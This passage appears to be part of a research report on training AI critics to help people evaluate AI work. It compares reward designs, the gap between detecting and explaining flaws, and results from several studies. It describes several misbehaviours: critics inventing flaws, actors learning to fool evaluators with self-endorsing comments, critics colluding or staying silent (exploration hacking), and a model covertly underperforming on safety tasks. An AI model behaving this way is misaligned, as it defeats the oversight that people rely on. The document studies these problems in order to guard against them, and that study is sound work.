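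The calculation assumes that persuasiveness has no limit, but checking can impose one. An evaluator who traces the tree program on n = 3 and s = 3 will reject a false counterexample however well the critic words it. A reply to Yudkowsky similarly argued that if a person judged each step of a proof separately, harder theorems would not need more complicated steps, so the same breakdown need not occur in mathematics. Ngo largely accepted Yudkowsky's argument, but hoped that debate would raise the complexity of the arguments people can judge reliably, and that it would work for long enough to help find a better method.

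The experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues fits the pattern Yudkowsky describes, since a small model trained for long enough found a trick that fooled much stronger evaluators. But those evaluators were AI models, and a person would notice at once that the essay was missing. Elasky and colleagues did not train a model to fool their evaluators, so their successes show that weak models can use honest criticism of checkable work, but not how well those models would resist a critic trained to mislead them. It is uncertain how well human evaluators can judge work like the proposals in TASTE even when no AI is trying to persuade them, since experienced researchers reading alone agreed little more often than chance.

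## Can a different reward keep the critic honest?

A critic that earns 1 − J(a,c) gains from any critique the evaluator believes, true or false. Several research groups have tried rewards or filters that depend on something other than whether the critique convinces the evaluator. The table shows how these methods would treat an invented flaw in each of the hospital plans, such as a false claim that the new system has no licence.

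| What earns the reward | What someone must supply | Invented flaw in plan A (good) | Invented flaw in plan B (flawed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering approval | The evaluator's score | Rewarded if believed | Rewarded if believed |
| A correct verdict | Ground truth for the plan | No reward | Full reward |
| A good revision | Ground truth for the revised plan | Rewarded if the actor ignores it | Rewarded if the actor repairs the plan anyway |
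| A good revision and a relevant critique | The same, plus a relevance check | No reward if the check works | No reward if the check works |
| A correct verdict and agreement with a human critique | Ground truth and a human critique | No reward | Reward for the verdict only |
| A correct verdict and a sound critique | Ground truth and a reviewer of critiques | No reward | No reward if the reviewer notices |

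### Rewarding a correct verdict

Suppose each critique ends with a verdict v(c), which is 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", and let T(a) be the correct verdict on the action. The critic's reward is

R = 1 if v(c) = T(a), and 0 otherwise.

The evaluator's opinion no longer affects the reward. For plan A, the critic receives a reward of 1 for reporting no serious flaw and 0 for claiming that the plan will lose patient records. The original formula gave those two critiques 0.2 and 0.85, respectively. Google DeepMind has also trained a critic on true labels in this way.

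The reward ignores everything in the critique except the verdict. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to grade written mathematical proofs. Experts had given each proof a score s of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the model earned 1 − |s′ − s| for predicting the score s′. It could therefore earn full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score, even if it invented the errors it described.

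This kind of mismatch is common when there are only two possible verdicts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their reasons with critiques written by people. When the models chose the right response, their critiques were flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for such comparisons. On mathematics problems, right answers rarely came with invalid reasoning, because a number is harder to guess than one of two options.

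### Rewarding a better revision

Another approach is to show the critique to the actor, let it revise its action to a′, and reward the critic if the revision is good, so that R = T(a′). *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen et al., 2025) did this with programming problems, counting a revised program as correct if it passed a set of tests. A Qwen model solved 7.88% of the problems in one benchmark without a critic and 11.76% with the trained critic.

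This reward discourages false alarms, since a critique that spoils a correct program earns nothing. Before reinforcement learning, when the critic had only imitated example critiques, its advice turned a correct program into an incorrect one in 3.03% of all cases, which was more than a third of the programs that had been correct. Training on revisions reduced the overall rate to 0.85%.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding the critic only for the revisions it led to left it poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. They tested three such rewards on school mathematics problems. Rewarding a correct revision, T(a′), or its improvement over the original answer, T(a′) − T(a), made the critic too conservative. Its advice turned fewer right answers wrong, but it did not get much better at correcting wrong ones. The third reward gave 1 for correcting a wrong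 answer, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 otherwise. This made the critic too aggressive, so it corrected more wrong answers but continued to turn right ones wrong.

The third reward encourages interference. Suppose the critic thinks an answer is wrong with probability p, and asking for changes is as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Under T(a′), asking for changes earns more when p is above 1/2. Under the third reward, it earns more when p is above 1/6, because spoiling a right answer lowers the reward by only 0.2. The improvement reward gives the same threshold as T(a′), since the critic cannot change T(a).

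None of these thresholds helps a critic that estimates p badly. Xi and colleagues found that under each reward, the critic became better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind. They suggest that rewards based on the actor's revision do too little to train the critic to judge the original answer.

Their remedy has two stages. The critic first trains only on correct verdicts. It then trains on

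R = T(a′) + β × (1 if v(c) = T(a), and 0 otherwise),

where β sets the weight of the verdict, and a penalty keeps the critic from drifting far from the first-stage version. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen actor answered correctly with no critic, with a critic trained by the method of Xie and colleagues, and with the two-stage critic.

| Problems | No critic | Revision reward | Two-stage reward |
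|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 53.9% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 81.4% | 87.7% |
| AQuA | 63.4% | 65.0% | 65.8% |
| SVAMP (not used in training) | 80.3% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
| TheoremQA (not used in training) | 19.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% |

Compared with no critic, the two-stage critic added an average of 9.0 percentage points on familiar kinds of problem and 5.7 on unfamiliar ones. Compared with the revision reward, it added 3.9 and about 2.5 points, so much of the benefit came from having a trained critic at all. The critic's own verdicts improved more. On MATH, 85.2% were right, compared with 71.4% under the revision reward. The actor stayed fixed throughout, so these gains come from advice it received while answering and don't show what it would learn from being scored with such critiques.

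### When a good revision proves little

A good revision does not prove that the critique was valid. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) varied the critic and the actor separately on writing tasks. Larger critics wrote critiques that a model rated more highly, but the revisions improved little more on average. Given the same critique, larger actors made greater improvements. A critic rewarded for better revisions can therefore be rewarded when a capable actor ignores its advice, and go unrewarded when a weak actor fails to act on good advice.

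The critic might also solve the task instead of criticising. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) warn that on short, single-step tasks, the best critic may work out the answer and tell the actor to copy it. In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) deliberately have the critic answer the problem again. Its reward for correctness is reduced by the average accuracy of the models that answered first, so it earns the most when it is right and they were wrong. This can improve the final answer, but it doesn't give an evaluator a specific flaw to check.

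Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, add a relevance check to the test of the revision. They keep a critique only if

h = T(a′) × q(a,c)

equals 1, where q(a,c) is 1 if the critique is relevant and useful as guidance. The check is meant to remove vague critiques that happened to come before a good revision. It can't recover a valid critique that the actor was unable to use, because T(a′) is then 0.

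Jin and colleagues use h to filter critiques, not to reward the critic. A weak model criticises a stronger one, and the stronger model learns to answer as it would have after reading the critiques that pass. They first tested the effect of critique quality on a set of graduate-level science questions, reusing one critique for all 16 attempts at each question. With a critique that had earlier turned a wrong answer into a right one, at least one attempt was correct on 92.4% of questions. The figure was 87.4% with a random critique, 83.8% with no critique, and 83.3% with a critique that had made a right answer wrong. Some of the best critique's lead comes from selection, because the researchers chose it by checking which revisions were correct.

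During training, the stronger model's average accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but ended at 39.3%, so the evidence for reasoning tasks is weak. Jin and colleagues motivate the method with tasks where reliable labels may be unavailable, but their filter requires knowing whether each revision is correct.

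### Matching human critiques

People's judgements can replace an answer key. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, kept only model-written critiques whose scores agreed with people's preferences between two responses. A critique can pass that test and still give bad reasons, so Wang and colleagues also compared the reasons with those a person had written. Their reward is

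- 0 if the critic chooses the wrong response;
- 1 if it chooses the right response but its critique does not match the human one;
- 1 + λ if it chooses the right response and its critique matches.

A critique counts as a match if its main points and those of a human critique have an F1 score above 0.5. Another model extracts and compares the points. In a test on 49 examples, this was much more reliable than asking a model directly whether a critique was sound. GPT-5 mini judged 49% of the critiques correctly on its own and 86% when it could compare them with a human critique. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 73% and 92%.

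The critic still learned to exploit the comparison. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only recall, the share of the person's points that the critic mentioned, the critic produced far too many criticisms. When they rewarded F1, the critic repeated the same criticism many times after longer training, and they had to instruct the comparing model to look for repetition.

Few datasets include human critiques, so the researchers trained another model to predict the reward for examples without them and kept updating it as the critic changed. Adding the reward for matching critiques improved a 7-billion-parameter model on all seven benchmarks they tested. The average gain across the individual scores is about 1.9 points, although the published averages differ by 3.2. Four AI judges preferred responses from actors trained with the resulting evaluator in 52% of comparisons, compared with 39% for actors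 trained with an evaluator that learned from verdicts alone.

Rewarding a critic for matching human critiques can also discourage it from reporting what people miss. If the person who reviews plan B overlooks the deletion step and complains only about the cost, the critic gets the bonus for making the same complaint but no credit for reporting the deletion. CriticGPT's reward partly avoided this problem because most raters knew which bug to look for.

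### Penalising spurious critiques

A developer could keep the original reward and subtract a penalty when a reviewer finds that a critique is spurious:

R = 1 − J(a,c) − λs(c),

where s(c) is 1 if the reviewer flags the critique and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reviewer flags a fraction d of spurious critiques and, by mistake, a fraction e of honest ones. For plan A, the false claim about lost records earns 0.85 − λd on average, and the honest complaint about the delay earns 0.3 − λe. The honest complaint earns more only if

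λ(d − e) > 0.55.

If the reviewer flags 60% of spurious critiques and 10% of honest ones, a penalty of 1.2 can meet this condition. If the rates are 35% and 25%, the penalty has to exceed 5.5. The true critique of plan B's deletion step would then earn less than −0.57 on average, while raising no objection would earn 0.1. A penalty large enough to stop the critic from lying about plan A would therefore also stop it from pointing out the real problem with plan B's deletion step. No penalty works if the reviewer flags both kinds of critique equally often.

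The penalty is therefore only as good as the reviewer, who must decide whether a persuasive critique is true. This is the original problem again, now applied to critiques. If the actor can rebut the critique, the reviewer has another argument to consider but still has to decide which side is right.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* provides the best evidence that an extra level can help. Experts rated the quality of the proof-grading model's critiques, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model to predict these ratings. They then multiplied the original reward by the second model's rating m:

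R = (1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

An invented error now reduces the reward even if the score is right. Average critique quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. However, the second model both helped set the reward and measured the improvement.

In the last two rounds, the system labelled new proofs in place of humans. It generated many critiques of each proof, checked every alleged flaw with several further reviews, and accepted a low score only if enough critiques were confirmed. If no alleged flaw was confirmed, the proof got full marks. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks. Experts judged that the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

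The approach succeeded because checking an alleged flaw in a proof is easier than finding one, and because experts could reliably rate both proofs and critiques at the start. The safety researchers in TASTE agreed with each other too little to rate as reliably. Recursive evaluation would address this by having AI help the reviewer too.

### What replaces the answer key?

The best-grounded rewards need ground truth for either the original action, T(a), or its revision, T(a′). A developer who has that ground truth can also use it to reward the actor directly, and so has the least need for a critic. Neither value is available on fuzzy tasks, where a critic would be most useful.

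One way around this is to replace ground truth with another model's score. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues do this for writing and research reports. Their scoring model reads the task, the original response, the critique and the revision, and scores from 1 to 10 whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, and whether that aspect improved. This addresses the problem of crediting a critic for advice the actor ignored. As the critic and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen actor were trained alternately, the actor's score on a writing benchmark rose from 72.3 to 76.7. A model also assigned the benchmark scores, so the gain shows that two AI evaluators agree, which is weaker than showing that the critiques were valid.

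Xi and colleagues made a similar substitution when they applied their two-stage method to news summaries. They used a reward model's scores as the "true" quality of each summary, and the average gap between those scores and the critic's fell from 2.77 to 0.98 on a ten-point scale. The critic had learned to predict the reward model's scores, including any errors in them. A critic trained to agree with the models that gave fake refusals high scores could learn to praise those refusals too.

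### Can critics learn on checkable tasks and work on others?

A developer might instead train the critic on tasks with known answers and then use it on tasks without them. This would avoid the dilemma if honest criticism were a general skill.

Some results are encouraging. Xie and colleagues trained a critic only on programming, and it chose the better of two responses 64.3% of the time on JudgeBench, which also covers general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Polezhaev and colleagues trained a critic on questions that require combining facts from several passages, and rewarded it when the actor it advised succeeded. Without further training, the critic raised a larger Qwen model's success on customer-service tasks from 50.3% to 58.1% for retail and from 74.4% to 78.1% for airlines, although an untrained critic also raised the retail figure, to 53.8%. But another version of the trained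 critic lowered the same model's success on difficult web searches from 48.8% to 44.5%.

Verdicts seem to transfer less well than useful advice. When Xi and colleagues paired their two-stage critic with a stronger reasoning model, its verdicts were right 93.0% of the time on familiar mathematics problems but only 51.1% on TheoremQA, which covers university mathematics, engineering, physics and finance. The TheoremQA figure was about twice the accuracy of the other trained critics. But the actor got 21.6% of the TheoremQA problems right at first, so a critic that rejected every answer would have been right 78.4% of the time. The two-stage critic must have endorsed many wrong answers.

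All these tests had known answers, so they show transfer between checkable tasks. *ReCrit*, a 2026 study of scientific question answering, rewarded models for correcting wrong answers and penalised them for abandoning right ones when criticised. This improved accuracy on questions with fixed answers, but the researchers expect open-ended tasks to need stronger evaluators. Wang and colleagues say their method may not transfer directly to fully open-ended tasks.

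Research on reinforcement learning in general also gives reason for doubt. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that when a program checked answers to provide the reward, improvement on open-ended tasks levelled off whatever prompts the researchers used. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on checked mathematics problems did. The experiments did not involve critics, but this proposal needs transfer from checked tasks to open-ended ones, which was weaker than transfer in the other direction.

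A critic might find errors in mathematics by solving the problem again and comparing answers, but that method would not help it judge a research plan, which has no single right answer. A more direct test would be to train a critic on mathematics and code, then ask experts whether its criticisms of less clear-cut work are correct and important. Kim, Yoon and colleagues had experts judge AI reviews of scientific papers in this way.

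## Which bad actions will a critic fail to expose?

Rewards that discourage spurious critiques can't reveal a flaw that the critic fails to expose. The condition on bad actions requires each one to have a critique that lowers approval to α or below, and the critic also has to find that critique. More training may help the critic find an effective critique if one exists, but it can't help if no critique would convince the evaluator. The table gives an example of each cause of failure for the hospital's new record system.

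| Why the flaw stays hidden | Example |
|---|---|
| The critic does not know of it | The new software corrupts files under heavy use, but nobody has reported the fault |
| The critic detects a problem but cannot explain it | The plan resembles many that failed, but no single step looks wrong |
| The evaluator lacks the concepts to follow the explanation | The danger comes from a pattern of interactions that people have no name for |
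| The actor has learned what the critic misses | The plan puts the deletion step in a technical appendix that the critic handles badly |
| The critic does not try | The critic detects the deletion step and reports no problem |

### Flaws the critic does not know about

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that models may struggle to criticise their own work, because a model aware of a flaw would not have produced it. Saunders and colleagues raise the same doubt, but reply that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. The doubt also assumes that the actor is trying to avoid flaws. An actor trained on approval may propose a flawed plan because evaluators like it, and a critic built from the same model could then use what the model knows about the flaw. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to write both summaries and critiques because they expected the critic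 to know about any mistake that the model knew about when writing the summary.

The remaining flaws are those the model doesn't know about as either actor or critic. Christiano's argument for AI-assisted supervision allows for these, since the evaluation only has to account for what the actor knows. But they can still affect what the actor learns. If the software that corrupts files is also the cheapest, plans that use it will get higher approval, and training will favour them even though neither the actor nor the critic has any information about the fault.

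A critic can still expose a flaw that the evaluator doesn't know about, if the evaluator can verify it once it is described. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. People would label code containing it as safe, so a model trained to predict their labels would approve the code. A critic could still describe the vulnerability, and a person could then check that it was real.

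In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike gives an example of a flaw people could easily miss. An AI that controls only the random numbers used to train another model can plant a backdoor in that model, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. An evaluator who did not know this was possible would overlook the flaw in the training code. Leike adds that if code is too dangerous to run before review, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

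### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

A model might detect that an answer is bad without being able to say why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities, which they called G, D and C:

- **Generation (G)** is the average quality of the model's answers.
- **Discrimination (D)** is the quality of the answer that the model selects from two of its own, using its estimate of whether people would find a flaw in each.
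- **Critique (C)** is the quality of the answer selected from two by comparing the model's critiques of them. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the less damaging critique wins.

The gap between any two abilities is the difference between these scores. Suppose that half of the model's answers are good. An answer picked at random is good 50% of the time, and a perfect choice between two is good 75% of the time, because both are bad in a quarter of pairs. If a fraction p of answers are good, and a method flags a fraction r of bad answers and no good ones, the selected answer is good with probability

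p + r × p(1 − p).

A model that recognises 80% of its bad answers would score 70% on discrimination. If it could explain what is wrong with only 50% of its bad answers, it would score 62.5% on critique. The 7.5-point gap comes from flaws that the model detects but cannot explain to a person.

Saunders and colleagues measured the gaps on summaries and on their four program-checked artificial tasks.

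| Task | What a critique must identify | Which ability was better? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise one aspect of a text | Any flaw in the summary | Discrimination |
| 3-SAT: choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a formula holds | A clause that fails | Discrimination |
| Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critique |
| Answer several reading-comprehension questions | A wrong answer and the right one | Critique |
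| Put words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Critique, according to the paper's appendix |

Choosing answers by discrimination or by critique gave better results than choosing at random, except where a model could not do the task at all. As models got larger, the gap between discrimination and critique stayed about the same on summaries, may have narrowed on most of the artificial tasks, and widened on reading comprehension.

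Saunders and colleagues suspect that a model could explain more flaws than it recognised because of how they measured critique. A critic can guess that the fourth digit of a sum is wrong, and a program then checks the guess. The discriminator gets no such help. In actual use, a person checking critiques would give the critic the same advantage.

The measure can also exaggerate how much a model knows about flaws. A discriminator judging summaries might recognise the style of a writer whose work tends to get more criticism, and mark the summary down without detecting any flaw that a critique could explain.

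In another test, the model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones. Saunders and colleagues generated several critiques of each summary and judged the summary by the model's helpfulness score for the best critique. Accuracy rose with the number of critiques but levelled off below the discriminator's. They conclude that, for this task, rewarding the actor for surviving critiques might be no better than training it directly on people's judgements. They caution that their helpfulness score may have favoured nitpicks over serious flaws.

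### Why Leike watches this gap

Leike says the gap between discrimination and critique is probably the closest available measure of how well people can get a model to tell them what it knows. Developers train the discriminator on labelled examples, which should pick up any simple pattern in the model's internal activity that predicts a flaw, so it would be hard for the model to hide relevant knowledge from the discriminator. A large gap would mean that models detect many flaws they don't report when asked.

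Leike found the measured gap surprisingly small. Researchers at OpenAI then looked for a clearer example on toy tasks and on a set of programs built for the purpose, but did not find one. Leike took this as evidence that the models of the time were good at reporting what was wrong with their work, though it worried him that the gap did not shrink in larger models. He also thinks AI can help with safety research despite some gap, as long as people have another way to find the flaws that models don't report.

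A small gap on summaries is weak evidence that the gap is also small on harder work. The discriminator learns from human labels, so it is a good measure of the model's knowledge only where people can recognise flaws. On fuzzy tasks, developers may not know how good either the actor or the discriminator is.

Later experiments, such as those by Wang and colleagues, show that correct verdicts still often come with bad explanations. Some of those verdicts were probably lucky guesses, so hidden knowledge does not account for all of the mismatch.

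*The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of gap between generating and verifying. A computational gap occurs when checking a solution is easier than finding it. A factual gap is like the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list. The kind of gap affects what evidence a critic can give the evaluator. A critic that finds a failing clause in a 3-SAT answer can point to the clause, but one that only recognises that a name is wrong may have no evidence to offer.

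### Reasons that do not fit into words

Most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular cat is not a dog. Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to have reasons that are similarly hard to explain. A model may act on statistical patterns in a huge dataset, or on concepts learned from experience that have no short description. They want oversight to take such reasons into account, but most of the methods they discuss depend on an AI giving explanations or arguments.

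Leike describes a model that predicts biological processes in detail but cannot explain them. It could design a drug by predicting its effects on the body. People could test the drug in trials, but they would miss side effects that take many years to appear. Even a critic with the same predictive ability could not help if it could say only that the drug seemed dangerous.

Leike proposes making the actor supply the evidence. Suppose the actor writes a program that works only if some large number N is prime, and offers only its "intuition" that N is prime. The critic can point out that the actor has given no evidence, without having to prove that N has a divisor, and people can reject the program. This works whether the actor is right about N or is trying to sneak in a bug.

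The drawback is that people also reject good programs. "There is no evidence for this" is an equally convincing critique of good and bad actions that rest on an unexplained judgement. If approval of both falls to 0.2, the actor can't learn which is better, but it can still learn to propose another action that it can justify, if one exists. Leike accepts that this may mean using much less efficient code or having people do some tasks themselves. He does not expect this to be among the hardest obstacles to making AI safe.

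### Knowledge that a model does not report

Latent knowledge is information that a model uses but does not report. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting it. Better feedback from people may not be enough to do this, because a model could fit the same feedback either by reporting what it has worked out or by predicting what a well-informed person would conclude and reporting that.

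Suppose a model is asked whether a drug is safe. It can report its own prediction or say what a person would conclude from the trials. Both give the same answer about side effects that appear within a week, since people can check them. For damage that appears after 20 years, the model might predict harm while a person would conclude that the drug is safe. If training covers only questions people can check, both ways of answering get the same reward, so training does not favour honestly reporting the model's own prediction.

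A critic rewarded for lowering approval may also fail to expose flaws that are hard to explain, because in reinforcement learning a model can learn only from critiques that it tries and that succeed. Suppose the real flaw in a plan involves a concept the evaluator doesn't know, and the critic finds an explanation the evaluator can follow only once in 10,000 attempts. A familiar complaint about cost succeeds one time in five. In 1,000 attempts at each, the critic will receive about 200 rewards for the complaint, and there is a 90% chance that it will receive none for explaining the real flaw. Training therefore makes the critic complain about cost more often and try to explain the real flaw less often.

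The critic may still discover arguments that no person has thought of, like the one about the unknown security vulnerability. But training favours arguments that people can follow using concepts they already have. The evaluator can therefore judge that a critic is steadily improving even if the critic never conveys the knowledge that people most need from it.

Some researchers have tried to read a model's knowledge from its internal activity instead of asking the model. Shah and colleagues describe one method that searches this activity for a pattern that behaves like truth, giving a statement and its negation opposite values. The method sometimes separated true statements from false ones, but later work showed that arbitrary features could meet the same requirement, and that in practice the method found whichever feature was most prominent in the data. Other methods learn from statements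 that people have labelled true or false. They work well on such statements, but nobody knows how well they will work on questions too hard for people to answer.

A critic could also use such tools to argue that an actor is misleading the evaluator. Shah and colleagues warn that training against the tools could teach the actor to defeat them, so developers could no longer trust the tools to check whether the model is safe.

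### Can the actor learn what its critic misses?

A critic that misses flaws at random may still provide a useful reward. In the hospital example, noticing plan B's deletion step in a third of attempts would be enough to favour plan A. The danger is greater if the critic always misses the same kind of flaw, because every reward then gives the actor information about what the critic misses.

Suppose half of an actor's plans are good and have an approval of 0.7 after criticism. Another 47.5% have flaws that the critic exposes, and end up at 0.2. The remaining 2.5% have a flaw that the critic always misses, and end up at 0.9. The actor draws n plans and proposes the one with the highest approval, as in Arcadia Alignment's simulation. A larger n represents more training.

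| Plans drawn, n | Proposes a plan with an exposed flaw | Proposes a plan with a hidden flaw | Proposes any bad plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 2.5% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 9.6% | 14.7% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

At first, training removes more bad plans than it adds. Later, almost every plan has the flaw that the critic misses, even though the critic began by exposing 95% of bad plans. Selection by reward is enough to cause this, even if the actor does not understand the critic. A developer with ground truth could see which flaws the critic had missed and train it on them, but on a fuzzy task, nobody has a complete list of the criticisms the critic should have made.

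The usual reply is that the critic keeps learning too. As plans with the hidden flaw become more common, the critic sees more of them, and it can get a high reward by finding an objection that works. Suppose it finds one by chance once in every 1,000 attempts. If 2.5% of 10,000 plans have the flaw, the critic gets 250 attempts and succeeds 0.25 times on average. If 92% have it, the critic gets 9,200 attempts and succeeds about nine times, and each success makes the objection more likely in future. If the actor and critic are the same model, the critic also benefits from whatever the actor learns about the task.

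This is a good reply when the critic can find the objection and the evaluator can understand it. Even then, the actor may propose many bad plans before the critic catches up, so a developer who stops training at the wrong moment could deploy an actor that still proposes them. If the critic can't explain a flaw, or the evaluator lacks the concepts to understand it, there is no chance of a convincing objection and practice won't help. Training would then push the actor towards plans with exactly those flaws. Debate has a similar problem with arguments that contain a flaw neither side can locate.

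### A critic that does not try

The critic has a reason to expose plan B, since it earns 0.8 for describing the deletion step and 0.1 for saying nothing. But a critic that had developed aims of its own might accept the lower reward to let the plan through, especially if the actor shared those aims. Shah and colleagues argue that an opponent would expose a dishonest answer, but this applies only if the opponent tries to win.

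They discuss the same risk for an AI evaluator, which might collude with the actor by choosing not to flag bad behaviour. If it stayed silent only occasionally, the cases it did flag would probably still be enough to train the behaviour away. The same is true of a critic. If it exposes plan B with probability e and otherwise stays silent, plan B earns 0.9 − 0.7e on average. This is below plan A's 0.7 when e is above 2/7, so training favours plan B only if the critic stays silent more than 71% of the time.

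A critic that always stayed silent could also escape correction. Training reinforces what a model tries, so it can't reinforce exposing bad actions if the critic never exposes one. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model avoids trying a highly rewarded behaviour so that training will not strengthen it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) examines what a developer would have to show to argue that debate had made a system safe, and its requirements include a solution to exploration hacking.

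AI systems can hold back effort without a strategic plan to do so. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly done worse work on safety research than on comparable tasks, though OpenAI had no evidence that this was strategic.

Training on examples is harder for a model to subvert than reinforcement learning, because the model does not choose which behaviour to try. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a capable model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on expert demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability without the password. A developer could train a critic in the same way on written critiques of known flaws. This would help with flaws that people can describe, but people can't write critiques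 of flaws that only the model detects.

Developers can also plant flaws and check whether the critic reports them. Shah and colleagues recommend making small changes to real work, so that an AI evaluator cannot tell a test from a real case. An actor and a critic could still coordinate on a signal that the tests do not contain, such as an unusual phrase. Rewording the actor's output and removing irrelevant details would make this harder.

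The critic could instead be an earlier model that developers already trust. It would be less likely to share the actor's hidden aims, but it might also have less knowledge than the actor and miss flaws that a critic built from the actor's model would detect.

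## Does training against a critic produce better actions?

Training against a critic that misses some flaws and invents others may still produce better actions than training without a critic. Researchers can test this by training the same model both ways and scoring the results against an answer key. Kenton and colleagues did this with competition mathematics. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call the result the first evidence that such training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary RLAIF, though they consider exploitation of the evaluator an open problem.

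### Three sources of reward

The researchers trained their Gemini 2.5 Flash class model in three conditions. In the baseline, its reward was the share of the weaker evaluator's eight votes that it won. In the second condition, it also trained as the critic, and the evaluator read a short critique before voting. In the third, the answer key supplied the reward. This serves as a ceiling because no evaluator can judge final answers more accurately than the key. The researchers froze the evaluator, so the same trick could fool it throughout training.

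The evaluator was warned about some tricks. Its instructions were to judge only the final answer, ignore persuasive language and reject solutions that relied on advanced results without proving them. When a critic took part, the evaluator was also told that the critic had orders to find flaws even in correct solutions.

The table shows the highest accuracy on problems kept out of training.

| Source of the actor's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
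|---|---|---|
| Evaluator alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Evaluator after reading a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

The answer key beat the evaluator alone by 4.7 percentage points, and adding a critic gained 2.1 of them. The critic therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

of the gap.

Because the gap is so narrow, small errors change this percentage a lot. If the true peak without a critic were half a point higher and the true peak with one were half a point lower, the critic would have recovered only 26% of the gap. If the errors ran the other way, it would have recovered 60%. The ceiling comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues also note that they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes their results look more certain than they are.

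### Holding the peak

The difference in peak accuracy matters less than what happened afterwards. Without a critic, accuracy soon began to fall while approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak.

The researchers located each peak with the answer key, which a developer would not have on a fuzzy task. Comparing peaks therefore makes the baseline look better than it would in practice, since it assumes that the developer stops training at the best moment. If accuracy without a critic later fell to 65%, say, a developer who stopped then would deploy a model almost ten points worse than one trained with a critic. A drawback of training with a critic is that it takes more steps to reach its peak.

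Kenton and colleagues do not know exactly why the critic raised the peak. They suspect the evaluator's verdicts stayed accurate for longer, so the actor kept learning mathematics instead of persuasion.

### Measuring the evaluator

To follow the quality of the verdicts, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Let TP be the number of correct solutions that the evaluator approves and FN the number it rejects. Let FP be the number of incorrect solutions it approves and TN the number it rejects. Then

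MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, the evaluator approved 540 of 900 good actions and rejected 90 of 100 bad ones. Its verdicts were right 63% of the time, and its MCC was 0.30. An evaluator that approved everything would be right 90% of the time, but it would not separate good actions from bad ones, and its MCC would be 0 by convention.

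The coefficient is closely related to the theory of Rad and colleagues, in which the actor's progress depends on (g − b)/σ. Here g and b are the approval rates for good and bad actions, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If p is the share of bad actions and each verdict is a single yes or no,

MCC = √(p(1 − p)) × (g − b)/σ.

A positive MCC means that g is greater than b, so the reward still favours good actions on average. The MCC can fall just because the actor improves and p shrinks, but that effect is small here. For an evaluator that approves 90% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones, the MCC falls only from 0.62 to 0.60 as the actor's accuracy rises from two thirds to three quarters. In the experiment, the MCC deteriorated only without a critic, which suggests that the evaluator judged less well in that case.

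### What the actor learned

The baseline actor learned to write comments in the voice of the evaluator or an imaginary critic, saying that its own solution was sound. About 90% of its solutions included these comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The evaluator became more superficial. Its visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it often repeated the actor's steps without questioning them.

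One of these solutions was to a problem about a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The actor assumed that letter 9 must be the first one typed in the afternoon. Each of the first seven letters is either still on the pile or not, so the actor answered 2⁷ = 128.

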